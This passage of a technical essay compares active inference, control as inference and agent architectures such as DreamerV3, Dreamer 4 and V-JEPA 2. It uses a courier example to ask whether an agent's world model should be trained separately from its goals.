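Whether this is a fault depends on how much the courier cares about parcels, which the formula can represent. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses expected free energy to choose what to show participants in an experiment, notes that $\ln\tilde p(o)$ can be read as a reward. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, being on time is worth $\ln 9\approx2.2$ more than being late. Taking the bridge means 0.1 fewer on-time parcels on average, so it loses 0.22 and gains 0.69. With a preference of 0.99 for being on time, the gap in value is 4.6 and the loss is 0.46,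 so the courier still takes the bridge. It chooses otherwise only when the preferred odds of being on time exceed 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999.

The formula has no explicit weight between learning and the goal, but the scale of the preferences acts as one. Writing 0.999 instead of 0.9 for on-time parcels reduces the risk of lateness the agent will accept in order to learn, though the designer may have meant only to state the preference more firmly. In *JAXbounce* (2026), a test of active inference on a game like Pong, the preference is a bell curve around the desired signal, and its width controls how strongly the agent prefers that signal. Halving the width multiplies the penalty for a given miss by four.

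The score also depends on which variables the model includes as hidden states. The calculation above treats traffic as random. If the model instead included each morning's traffic as a hidden state, which the arrival time then reveals, taking the road would yield about 0.67 of information. The road would then have the best score, 0.31, even though the town and the courier's preferences are the same.

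Friston, Parr and colleagues argue in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025) that active inference has an advantage over reinforcement learning because it scores beliefs about states, while the usual value functions score the states themselves. They infer that the usual methods are suboptimal by construction. This seems right for an agent that ignores its own uncertainty, but a reward maximiser can also plan over its beliefs, as the courier with ten days of work did. The value of the trial to that courier grows with the number of days left, while the information gain is 0.69 however many days remain.

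The information term has the advantage of taking little computation. An agent that can't plan over its future beliefs may do better with a fixed bonus for learning than with none. In problems like the hovering drone's, where no action affects how much the agent learns, the term is the same for every plan and so doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

### The dark room

According to an old objection to active inference, an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there because nothing in it is hard to predict, but people generally don't do this.

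The usual reply is that what surprises an agent depends on what kind of agent it is. Friston and colleagues describe an organism as something that keeps returning to certain characteristic states, and they put those states into its model as priors. Sitting in the dark without food is therefore very surprising for a human, however predictable the room is. In the courier example, staying in bed is likewise worse than either route, because it makes the parcel certain to be late, which carries a penalty of 2.30, and teaches the courier nothing.

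The reply works because of the preferences. With no preference between early and late, staying in bed would score as well as the road (0.69), and the bridge would beat both with a score of zero. An agent with a flat $\tilde p$ purely explores rather than shutting itself away. We therefore can't use the theory to work out what an agent will pursue until we specify $\tilde p$, just as we can't use decision theory to do so until we specify $U$. Friston and colleagues call the description "somewhat tautological", though they think it is useful in practice.

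The probabilities in $\tilde p$ are preferences, not forecasts. The courier can prefer being on time with probability 0.9 while predicting a 0.6 chance of being on time by road, and the calculation requires both numbers. If the preferred probability influenced the forecast, the courier would overestimate the chance of being on time by road.

### Success as an observation

Control as inference reaches a similar place without any theory of the brain. The roboticist Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account (he is not the Levine of *Math for AI safety*). To the usual states and actions he adds a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which is 1 if step $t$ counts as a success. Reward determines its probability:

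$$p(\mathcal{O}_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

So reward is the logarithm of the probability of success. Rewards must therefore be zero or less, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that one can shift any bounded reward to meet this requirement without changing the best policy.

The agent then pretends that it has observed success at every step, and infers what it must have done. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole course of events $\tau$ is

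$$p(\tau\mid\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The bracketed term comes from the world model, and the exponential term comes from the goal. If each action has only one possible outcome, the most probable sequence of events is the feasible one with the most reward, so inferring that sequence is a way of planning.

When outcomes are partly random, the same inference would also revise the agent's predictions of the world, so that it would count on being lucky. Levine prevents this by holding the dynamics fixed. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ whose courses of events,

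$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

are as close as possible to the distribution above. The dynamics appear in both expressions and cancel when one takes the divergence between them. What remains to be maximised is

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}_q\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. The agent maximises reward, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

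Suppose the courier's rewards are again the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected reward is $-0.98$ for the road and $-1.20$ for the bridge. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so the courier takes the road 55% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten raises this to 90%, and it approaches 100% as the multiplier grows. The scale of the reward matters, as it does in active inference, and here it sets how random the agent is. Levine notes that one can write this scale as an explicit temperature, which at least makes the choice visible to a designer.

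The courier goes to the bridge because the two rewards are close, not in order to learn. The trips would be just as frequent if the courier already knew that the bridge was open on half of all days at random. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) goes further, arguing that using the exponential of reward as the probability that an action is optimal isn't valid inference, that the resulting beliefs can be arbitrarily poor, and that agents built this way can fail in simple environments where they must explore persistently. Levine presents a generalisation of reinforcement learning that makes every method of approximate inference available for control, but he doesn't claim that it solves exploration.

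Control as inference treats choosing as a kind of inference, but it works in a world with chance only because the dynamics stay fixed, so the inference that sets the policy can't change the world model. This step is important to the question of separation because it keeps prediction and goal pursuit separate within a single formalism.

### Where the information term comes from

Active inference does have a term for learning, and its supporters see an advantage in deriving that term from the theory. They argue that an organism must minimise free energy, so the only policies it can expect to follow without contradiction are those that minimise free energy in the future. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it must minimise expected free energy.

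Millidge and colleagues deny that this follows. They take the formula for free energy, apply it to a future time and average over the observations the agent expects. The result contains an information-gain term with the opposite sign from the one in expected free energy, so the agent is penalised for gaining information. Ordinary free energy has the same feature, because it penalises beliefs for moving further from the prior than the data require. If the courier's preferences are the same whether the bridge is open or closed, this version scores the bridge at $1.20+0.69$, or about 1.90, and the road at 0.98, so the agent would avoid finding out whether the bridge is open. They conclude that the exploration bonus is built into the definition of expected free energy and doesn't come from variational inference.

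They propose replacing expected free energy with the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. They describe it as a fairly simple substitute, but the two can favor different choices. For the courier, the divergence measures how far each route's chances of being on time or late are from the preferred 0.9 and 0.1. The road scores 0.31 and the bridge 0.51, so the courier takes the road. Oddly, if offered one route that is on time on 90% of days and another that always is, this courier would choose the 90% route, because it matches the preferred frequencies exactly. Minimizing expected free energy would not make the courier prefer occasional failure.

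Millidge and colleagues point out that an agent would have trouble making accurate predictions if its only model were biased to predict what the agent wants. Their agent keeps an accurate model, learned from experience, and makes a temporary biased copy for planning, which is close to having a separate $P$ and $U$.

More recent work derives expected free energy from ordinary free energy by changing the model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) adds *epistemic priors*, extra factors that make informative states and actions more probable in advance. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends this to an agent that learns several parts of its model at once. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that adding these priors is exactly equivalent to adding certain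 entropy terms to the objective.

They also prove that this isn't yet planning. The inference can still settle on fortunate states that no policy could bring about, a problem Levine solved by fixing the dynamics. To become planning, the inference needs a further correction equal to the entropy of the agent's choice of action at each step. In their own experiments on three small grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without the planning correction or without the epistemic terms. In some of these worlds, a sensing action helped only by letting the agent learn about fixed features of its environment, as with crossing the bridge.

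This answers the mathematical objection from Millidge and colleagues, since one can now write the whole scheme as minimising free energy. But it doesn't show that curiosity follows from the theory alone, because the modeller still has to add a preference for information and a rule that the agent can't choose how chance events turn out.

The single objective also splits into separate terms when it is written out for a learning agent, as in *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026). One term fits the model to observed transitions, and the others favor a policy that does well under that model while keeping its actions varied. The paper compares the result to an existing family of model-based reinforcement-learning methods. This split supports Yudkowsky's complaint about theories that add unlike things together, though adding them does at least require a designer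 to put learning and goals in the same units.

Sharing one objective doesn't remove the difficulties of learning while acting. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, show that when a policy can respond to what it observes, expected free energy is a convex function of how often the agent visits each situation. With an ordinary reward, the objective would be a weighted sum of those frequencies. They also show that if the agent is learning its model at the same time, the policy changes the problem being solved, because the policy determines what data the model gets and the model determines which policy looks best.

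### Goals as models

Ngo's goal-models keep the idea that beliefs and goals are the same type of thing but drop most of the mathematics. *On Goal-Models* contrasts them with utility functions, which Ngo calls "global but shallow". A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, so it usually has to rely on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. A goal-model is "local but deep". For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind knows how each part should fit with the others, but may be unable to say how much worse another cathedral would be, or what gamble between two cathedrals they would accept.

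This lets us speak of the distance between how things are and how the agent wants them to be, and of reducing that distance. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

The difficulty is choosing between risky options. The courier's picture of a parcel arriving on time doesn't determine whether to take the road or the bridge, because either route could succeed or fail. Ngo accepts a version of this. A high school student who wants to run a large company can't steer towards the goal as the rocket does, and has to choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. He suggests that the standards for choosing come from another process of control, in which people act to maintain an identity such as "I'm a good person". Active inference avoids this difficulty by giving every outcome a preferred probability,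 but then $\ln\tilde p$ is effectively a utility function, and the architect's objection applies to it as well.

A commenter asks what makes some self-fulfilling identities preferable to others. One answer in the thread is that they fit better with earlier identities, and that this chain ends in whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded. On that answer, reward settles the choice, because accuracy doesn't, as with the runner. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world model is. He is dissatisfied with defining one by the observations it predicts, which seems to him like defining a parliament as something that produces laws. Goal-models are best taken as a suggestion about how people represent what they want, not as a design.

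### Building such an agent

Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone will program a general agent on the principles of active inference, and he finds it hard to say what the code for one would contain. He thinks model-based reinforcement learning can produce a general agent, because he believes the human brain has a reward function and learns to estimate future reward, and human brains have sent people to the moon.

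He is particularly sceptical that such an agent could get its preferences by observing what people do. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible. Even a visible movement may have been the result of a jostle rather than a decision. The outcomes people most want from a very capable system, such as a new invention, have never happened, so no record of behaviour contains them. He also thinks his argument about trial and error with thoughts applies here.

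Existing active inference programs mostly avoid the problem of observing people by having a designer supply the goals. Friston and colleagues' program learns a small arcade game. It starts with no model, builds one as it plays, and keeps the transitions that lead from one rewarded state to another without passing through penalised ones. They say that it aims to maximise the evidence for a model of rewarded behaviour, rather than to maximise reward. This is one objective in a strong sense, because the goal determines what the model contains. The model may therefore be of little use if the goal changes.

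*AXIOM* (2025) is the most direct comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning. Researchers at VERSES, a company where Friston works, built the agent, designed ten simple video games to test it, and ran the tests. AXIOM represents the screen as a set of objects, learns a few simple patterns of motion for them, and learns when they affect each other. It predicts reward as one more variable and chooses plans by expected free energy. The researchers compared it with BBF, which learns values directly, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model. Each agent had only 10,000 steps to learn each game, and every test was repeated ten times.

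AXIOM's average total reward was higher than both BBF's and DreamerV3's on six games, level with the better of them on two, and lower than both on two. According to the paper's text, AXIOM was at least on par on every game, but the paper's own results table contradicts this. Some of the differences were large, as on Gold, where AXIOM scored 190, BBF $-26$ and DreamerV3 $-21$. AXIOM also used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

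It is harder to say what this shows about active inference. When the researchers ran AXIOM without the information-gain term, its average score rose on eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but on Cross the score rose from $-68$ to $-7$. The researchers explain that the term sends the agent to situations that are informative but lose points. The term helped on Bounce, where removing it lowered the score from 27 to 8. AXIOM's advantage seems to come mostly from its built-in assumptions about objects, which suit these games and which its designers acknowledge engineering by hand. The same planner pursuing reward alone would apparently have done as well or better over 10,000 steps, though a longer run would give the agent more time to use what it learned.

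Akgül and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, write that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement-learning methods, and that researchers applying it have mostly rediscovered familiar exploration bonuses. Their own algorithm uses the theory's idea of planning in a compressed representation of the world. They tested it on 19 control tasks against several reinforcement-learning methods, including a version of the same algorithm without the active-inference component. They report that on seven tasks with simulated soft robots, its average rank for speed of learning was 1.5 out of four, compared with 2.0 for the version without that component. The algorithm has no explicit bonus for information and doesn't learn a model of how the world moves from one state to the next. It learns from a reward and estimates future reward, the two parts Byrnes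 expected a working agent to need.

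## Architectures that train the world model and the policy on separate objectives

Most engineers who build agents with world models train the world model for accuracy and the policy for reward, rather than using one score for both. They connect the two in a loop. The agent acts in the real environment and records what happens, and training adjusts the world model to predict those records better. Training then adjusts the policy inside the model, where mistakes do no harm, to collect more of the reward that the model predicts. The improved policy goes back to the real environment and produces new records.

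The courier could do this by logging every trip, correcting a map of the town each evening to fit the log, and then rehearsing routes on the map. Zhu also describes agents that plan with the model at the moment of acting, which would be like consulting the map at each junction. In both cases, the map has to fit the log, even if it shows no quick way to the customer. A *protected world model* is one trained in this way, only for accuracy and not for the agent's reward.

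### DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the best-known agent of this kind. It has three neural networks: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and an *actor*, or policy, that chooses actions. All three train at the same time, while the agent plays.

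The world model compresses each observation $x_t$ into a short code $z_t$ and keeps a running summary $h_t$ of the past, including the agent's own actions. From $h_t$ alone, it forecasts the code that is about to arrive. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, it reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. Training minimises the sum over time steps of

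$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}},$$

where

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}&=-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t),\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}&=\max\big(1,\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t))\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)]\big),\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}&=\max\big(1,\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t\mid h_t))]\big).\end{aligned}$$

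Here $p(z_t\mid h_t)$ is the forecast of the code, and $q$ is the code's distribution given the observation. The *stop-gradient* operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat whatever is inside its brackets as fixed. The dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ therefore moves the forecast towards the code, and the representation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, which has a tenth of the weight, moves the code towards the forecast.

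The second of these is risky because the encoder could give every image the same code, which would make the forecasts perfect but useless. Two features of the loss discourage this. The codes must contain enough information to reconstruct the image, and once the gap between forecast and code falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), closing it further does not lower the loss.

Reward appears in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ only as something to predict. The loss rises both when the model predicts a reward that doesn't arrive and when it misses one that does, so training doesn't push the model to overestimate reward.

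The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a recorded situation. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, the actor chooses again, and so on for 16 steps. (The table of settings in an earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, lists 15, presumably because it doesn't count the starting point.) In the video game Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, that is less than a second of play. The critic has to account for everything later. It learns to predict the return

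$$R_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\big],$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's own current estimate, $\lambda=0.95$, and the last return in the sequence is simply the critic's estimate there. The discount $\gamma=0.997$ reduces the weight of a reward to about 37% if it is 333 steps away, or 17 seconds in Minecraft.

Training then changes the actor to increase

$$\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t-v_t}{\max(1,S)}\right)\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\eta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)),$$

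where $s_t$ combines $h_t$ and $z_t$, $S$ is the typical spread of returns, and $\eta=0.0003$. Actions that lead to more than the critic expected become more likely, and the small entropy bonus keeps the actor's choices varied. Because of the stop-gradient, training can't improve this score by inflating the predicted return. It can only change how likely the actor is to take each action.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on over 150 tasks in eight groups, using the same settings for all of them. It beat PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in every group. On Atari games it also beat MuZero, which trains its model on reward and value. In Minecraft, the agent received one point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, such as a wooden pickaxe or an iron ingot. All ten training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples, and none of the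 other algorithms in the comparison found one.

Even at the end of training, the agent found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The environment was also easier than the ordinary game because crafting an item took a single action and blocks broke much faster. Breaking a block normally means holding a button down for hundreds of steps, which an untrained policy choosing among 25 actions would do by chance about once in $10^{560}$ attempts. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human. The full training run also took nine days on one graphics processor, but it ran 64 copies of the game at once, so the agent's total experience was considerably longer.

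In the most informative experiment on separation, Hafner and colleagues prevented different signals from shaping the world model's codes. On 14 tasks, the agent depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing observations, which is unrelated to the task, and less on the signals from predicting reward and value. Most of what the agent needed to represent could therefore come from an objective that ignores its goal. But the goal also has some influence on the standard DreamerV3's world model. Predicting reward and value helps determine which features of the world its codes record, although it doesn't bias the predictions towards favorable outcomes.

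### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

DreamerV3 trains its three networks together. Its successor separates them in time as well. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set Dreamer 4 the task of obtaining diamonds without ever playing Minecraft during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video from earlier frames and the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
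2. The system gains a policy, which learns to imitate the players' actions for a given task, and a reward predictor. The world model continues to train on video.
3. The policy practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning. The main network is now frozen, so that only the policy and the estimate of future reward can change.

As one precaution against the goal directly influencing the predictions, the second phase restricts access to the inputs that specify the task. The policy and the reward predictor receive these inputs, but the parts of the network that predict video don't. The task can therefore affect a predicted scene only through the actions the policy chooses.

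The other precaution is to keep clips selected for success out of the world model's prediction loss. Half of the training clips show players completing one of the tasks, which gives the policy more examples of success. The prediction loss applies only to the other half, drawn evenly from all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose players who jump over a stream of lava make it half the time. If the world model trained on both halves, and every jump in the selected half succeeded, three quarters of the jumps in its training data would be successful, and even a model trained purely for accuracy would predict a 75% chance of success. Protecting a world model therefore requires attention to its training data as well as its loss.

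In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent that started from a vision-language model and imitated the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11% of games. Training inside the world model improved on imitation most at the hardest milestones. Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in only about seven games, which shows that the method can work but not that it is reliable. Its diamond rate isn't directly comparable to DreamerV3's 0.4%, since Dreamer 4 could learn from human recordings but had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

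The forecaster in the opening example can't help anyone choose a route if it never sees which routes the couriers took. A world model likewise needs some data about actions, but Dreamer 4 shows that it can need very little. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. On one measure of image accuracy, 100 hours of actions improved the model's predictions of what an action would do by 85% as much as all 2,541 hours did. On another measure, they improved the predictions by just as much. When the model was given actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, it still predicted their effects fairly well in two other dimensions of the game that it had seen only in videos without actions. It could learn what the world looks like and how it moves from video alone, and needed relatively few examples with actions to learn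 what the controls do.

### LeCun's design and V-JEPA 2

Dreamer learns partly by reconstructing images, so it has to account for details that may not matter to any goal. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a world model that instead predicts an abstract representation of what comes next, which can leave out unpredictable and unimportant details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

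LeCun's design treats goals as costs. A fixed "intrinsic cost" measures the agent's discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. An *actor* proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts their results, and the actor revises its proposal to lower the predicted cost. A *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task, for example by setting what the perception module looks for. Training can change the world model and the critic but not the intrinsic cost, so the design keeps the goal fixed and also keeps it from influencing the world model. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into parts.

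Researchers at Meta built part of this design in V-JEPA 2 (Assran et al., 2025), which they trained in two stages without a reward. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts of a clip. They then froze that network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the representation changes when the arm moves.

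The goal enters only when the robot acts. A person supplies an image of the desired result. The system tries out many short sequences of movements in the model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal image, carries out the first movement and plans again. If $z_g$ is the representation of the goal image and $\hat z(a_{1:k})$ the predicted representation after $k$ movements, it looks for the movements that minimise

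$$\lVert \hat z(a_{1:k})-z_g\rVert_1 .$$

In two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, the arms picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object.

This separates prediction from goal pursuit more cleanly than Dreamer does, because someone can change the goal by changing the picture, without further training. But V-JEPA 2 has no configurator or critic, and in the pick-and-place tasks the researchers did part of what those modules would do by supplying images of intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the object. Pictures are also a limited way to specify goals. A picture can show a parcel on a doorstep, but not that the parcel should arrive before noon or that a closed bridge is a worse risk than a slow road.

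### A controller for learning itself

A later proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, includes a counterpart to the configurator. They argue that current AI systems learn essentially nothing once they are in use, because people do much of the work of learning for them. Engineers choose the data, the losses and the order of training. Dreamer 4 fits this description, since its designers chose the three phases and the clips the world model should learn from.

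Dupoux and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning that roughly match prediction and goal pursuit. *System A* learns from observation. At six months, for example, infants can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as individual human faces, but by nine months, after seeing many more human faces, they have specialised in human ones. *System B* learns from action. Toddlers, for example, learn to walk by trial and error, after stages of rolling and crawling that they didn't copy from adults.

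System A can absorb huge amounts of data, but it can't decide what data to get next and has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. System B can test causes and discover new solutions, but it needs many attempts and a clear reward. System A can make System B's learning easier by supplying compact descriptions of states and actions, a world model to practise in, and internal rewards for things like novelty.

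A third part, *System M*, would decide when the agent should watch, act, or practise in imagination, and send data to whichever system should learn from it. Dupoux and colleagues suggest creating System M by a process modelled on evolution. An outer search would vary System M and the starting states of A and B, let each version learn over a simulated lifetime, and keep those that end up behaving well. They present this as a roadmap, with no results yet to show whether it works.

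System M would also make it harder to protect the world model from the agent's goal. System A could still train purely on prediction error, but if System M gave it mostly successful lava jumps, it would overestimate the chance of success. The outer search would remove such a System M only if this optimism led to bad behaviour within the agent's lifetime. The goal would therefore influence the model's predictions by affecting which data it trains on. This is useful when it focuses training on relevant situations, but an unrepresentative sample of those situations would make the predictions less accurate.

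### Why designers protect the world model

A small calculation shows what happens without protection. Suppose the courier has records of many similar bridges, half of them open, and a model with a single parameter $p$, the chance that a bridge is open. Training for accuracy maximises the average log probability of the records, $\tfrac12\ln p+\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$, which gives $p=0.5$. Now suppose training also rewards the model for predicting successful deliveries, by adding $p$ to the score:

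$$\tfrac12\ln p+\tfrac12\ln(1-p)+p .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^2=\tfrac12$, so the model's estimate converges to about 71%. More records don't reduce this bias if the proportion of open bridges stays the same. Over one day, a courier who believes the model will choose the bridge over the road, which has a 60% chance of success, and deliver an average of 0.5 parcels instead of 0.6.

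In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Steven Byrnes argues against training perception on reward. If the brain's visual system learned from reward, and beautiful ocean scenes were rewarding, it would learn to see an ocean wherever it looked. He calls this wishful thinking. Training on prediction errors avoids this problem. It also provides more information, because an error shows how a prediction was wrong, while a reward only shows how good or bad the result was.

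Byrnes thinks of the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner whose model is protected from reward. In this view, reward trains the frontal lobe, which selects thoughts and actions, while the areas that process low-level sensory input learn by prediction. He originally supported this by pointing out that the basal ganglia, which are central to learning from reward, send signals to the frontal lobe but, with at least one exception, not to the other lobes.

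The evidence from neuroscience is mixed. Byrnes discusses experiments that found signs of reward in the primary visual cortex. In one, monkeys looked at dots whose colour determined how much juice or other reward they would get, and the response of visual neurons varied with the amount. He suggests that the monkeys paid more attention to the valuable dots, which would explain the result even if reward doesn't train the visual cortex. But he calls his reading of these papers quick and dirty, and he later warned that he no longer endorses everything in his post.

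One objection from readers was that experts learn to see differently, as when a practised chess player notices at once what matters on the board, so reward must shape perception. Byrnes replied that it does so indirectly, by training the frontal lobe to direct attention to useful things. The sensory areas learn faster about whatever has the person's attention, so they become much better at recognising things that matter to that person, but they still learn only from prediction.

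The other objection was that DeepMind had trained an entire network, from image to action, on Atari scores alone, and it didn't hallucinate high scores. Byrnes agreed that there is no problem in that case, because the score comes from the game and not from the network's view of it. People's rewards are different. A report card full of A+ grades is pleasant to see, but the brainstem can't read, so the reward depends on what the cortex takes the card to say. If the same reward also trained the cortex's reading, the cortex would learn to read every grade as an A+. Something similar may happen when people refuse to imagine an unbearable future, because the distress they are avoiding comes from their own forecast.

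A world model needs protection mainly when its own output helps determine the reward that trains it. This is true in Dreamer, where the actor's only reward during imagination is the reward that the model predicts. If imagined reward alone could adjust the whole network, the easiest way to increase that reward would be to predict more of it. Hafner and colleagues mention that they can get slightly better results by letting the third phase adjust the entire network, but only if they keep applying the prediction losses so that the network retains its other abilities.

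Byrnes's critic disagreed, arguing that an internal reward can train the whole system if it generally points in the right direction. Byrnes answered that this works only if the agent has many lives. In a video game, an agent that wrongly imagines it is safe will fall into a snake pit, start again and become less deluded, but a real animal would die before it could learn from the mistake.

### Where the learning signals come from

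Besides protection, a difference in training signals can be a reason to train the two parts separately. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that a learner gets the signal it needs for prediction directly, but has to construct the one it needs for action. He defines *credit assignment* as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy.

After a wrong prediction, a learner has seen what it should have predicted and can shift its predictions towards that observation. Learning from the outcome of an action is harder. A courier who delivers late, for example, doesn't know whether to blame the route, the time of departure or a conversation on the way. They also don't know how the other route would have gone, so they can't tell whether a half-hour delay was bad luck or better than the alternative.

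A model can fill both gaps. When a company's profits fall, it can use what it knows about how product quality affects sales, and which part of the factory affects quality, to decide what to change. It might also conclude that nothing needs changing because the whole economy is in recession. Demski conjectures that learning to act always divides into learning to predict, at least to predict how well things will go, and using those predictions to train a policy.

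This would apply even to algorithms that researchers call model-free. In actor-critic learning, the critic predicts future reward, so it is a limited kind of model. The apparent exception is the *policy gradient* method, which gives credit for a reward to every action that came before it. Useless actions get credit too, but this averages out over many repetitions, and the useful actions end up with more. Demski accepts that this works if the learner keeps returning to the same situation, but he doubts that it is enough for an agent in the real world, which might have to wait practically forever for the averages to settle.

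He notes that evolution does improve behaviour without a model, because reproductive success directly selects among genomes. But an individual animal can't learn this way, since the signal arrives through its death or its offspring. The outer search that Dupoux and colleagues propose would use this kind of signal to build the learner, but the learner would still need another signal to learn from.

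If Demski is right, agents need a protected layer that learns to predict and a second layer that uses it to learn what to do. He finds this unsatisfying because the predictive layer should spend its computation on what is important, which depends on the agent's goals. But letting goals influence that layer risks corrupting it. He gives the example of John Holland's classifier systems of the 1970s, in which small rules passed credit to one another for useful work. Some rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything, and this proved hard to prevent.

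Demski also doubts that an agent would keep such a layer if it could redesign itself. An agent that tries to maximise utility when it looks at the world and accuracy when it looks at its beliefs is in effect "two different consequentialist agents". If it broke free of this arrangement, it might destroy the structure that made it an agent. He labels the essay "slightly crazy" and says he doesn't hold these views with high confidence.

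In the courier example, the danger seems to depend on what the agent wants. Suppose someone offers to replace the courier's accurate estimate for the bridge, 50%, with the wishful 71%. The courier has to judge the offer with their present model, which predicts that accepting would lead them to take the bridge and deliver 0.5 parcels instead of 0.6. They should refuse if they want parcels to arrive, but accept if they want to *expect* parcels to arrive. An agent that wants the outcome itself therefore has a reason to protect its model, just as it has a reason to protect its eyes.

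Even that agent would change the layer. It would stop learning about streets where it never delivers, and it might accept a false belief that brought practical benefits, for example if customers could see its confidence in its face and gave confident couriers more work. Demski's objection is therefore strongest against a layer that pursues accuracy about everything. It is much weaker against a layer in which the goal determines which questions to answer but only evidence determines the answers, which is close to what Byrnes believes attention does in the brain.

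### What separate training leaves joined

The policy still affects what the world model learns when the two have separate objectives. DreamerV3 trains its world model on the actor's experience, so the model becomes more accurate about the places the actor goes, even though its loss function doesn't give them extra weight. The certainty-equivalent courier, who acts as if its map were correct, has the same problem. If the map undervalues the bridge, the courier keeps to the roads and never gets the evidence to correct the map.

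An agent that keeps collecting data tends to correct its optimistic errors and keep its pessimistic ones. When its world model overestimates the reward from an action, the agent takes that action and the resulting data corrects the model, but it rarely tries actions whose reward the model underestimates. DreamerV3's entropy bonus helps a little by making the actor try actions that don't look best.

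An agent that learns only from recordings can't correct either mistake. Dreamer 4's model learned the results of actions that human players took, and they presumably had little reason to try most of the foolish actions an untrained policy might. When Hafner and colleagues left out the videos of one of the game's other dimensions, the model predicted scenes from that dimension poorly.

The planner also affects how much the model's errors matter, because it searches for the plan with the best prediction, and a prediction can be the best because it is wrong. Suppose the courier can choose among many routes, all of which actually succeed on 60% of days. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate:

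| Routes compared | Average predicted success of the chosen route | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 68% | 60% |
| 100 | 73% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 60% |

The optimism comes from the planner's search, and it gets worse as the planner gets more powerful. The model was never rewarded for optimism, and its estimates have no overall bias. In this example, the optimism only makes the courier's estimate less accurate, because the routes are equally good. If some routes were worse but harder to predict, the planner would tend to choose them because of the larger errors in their estimates.

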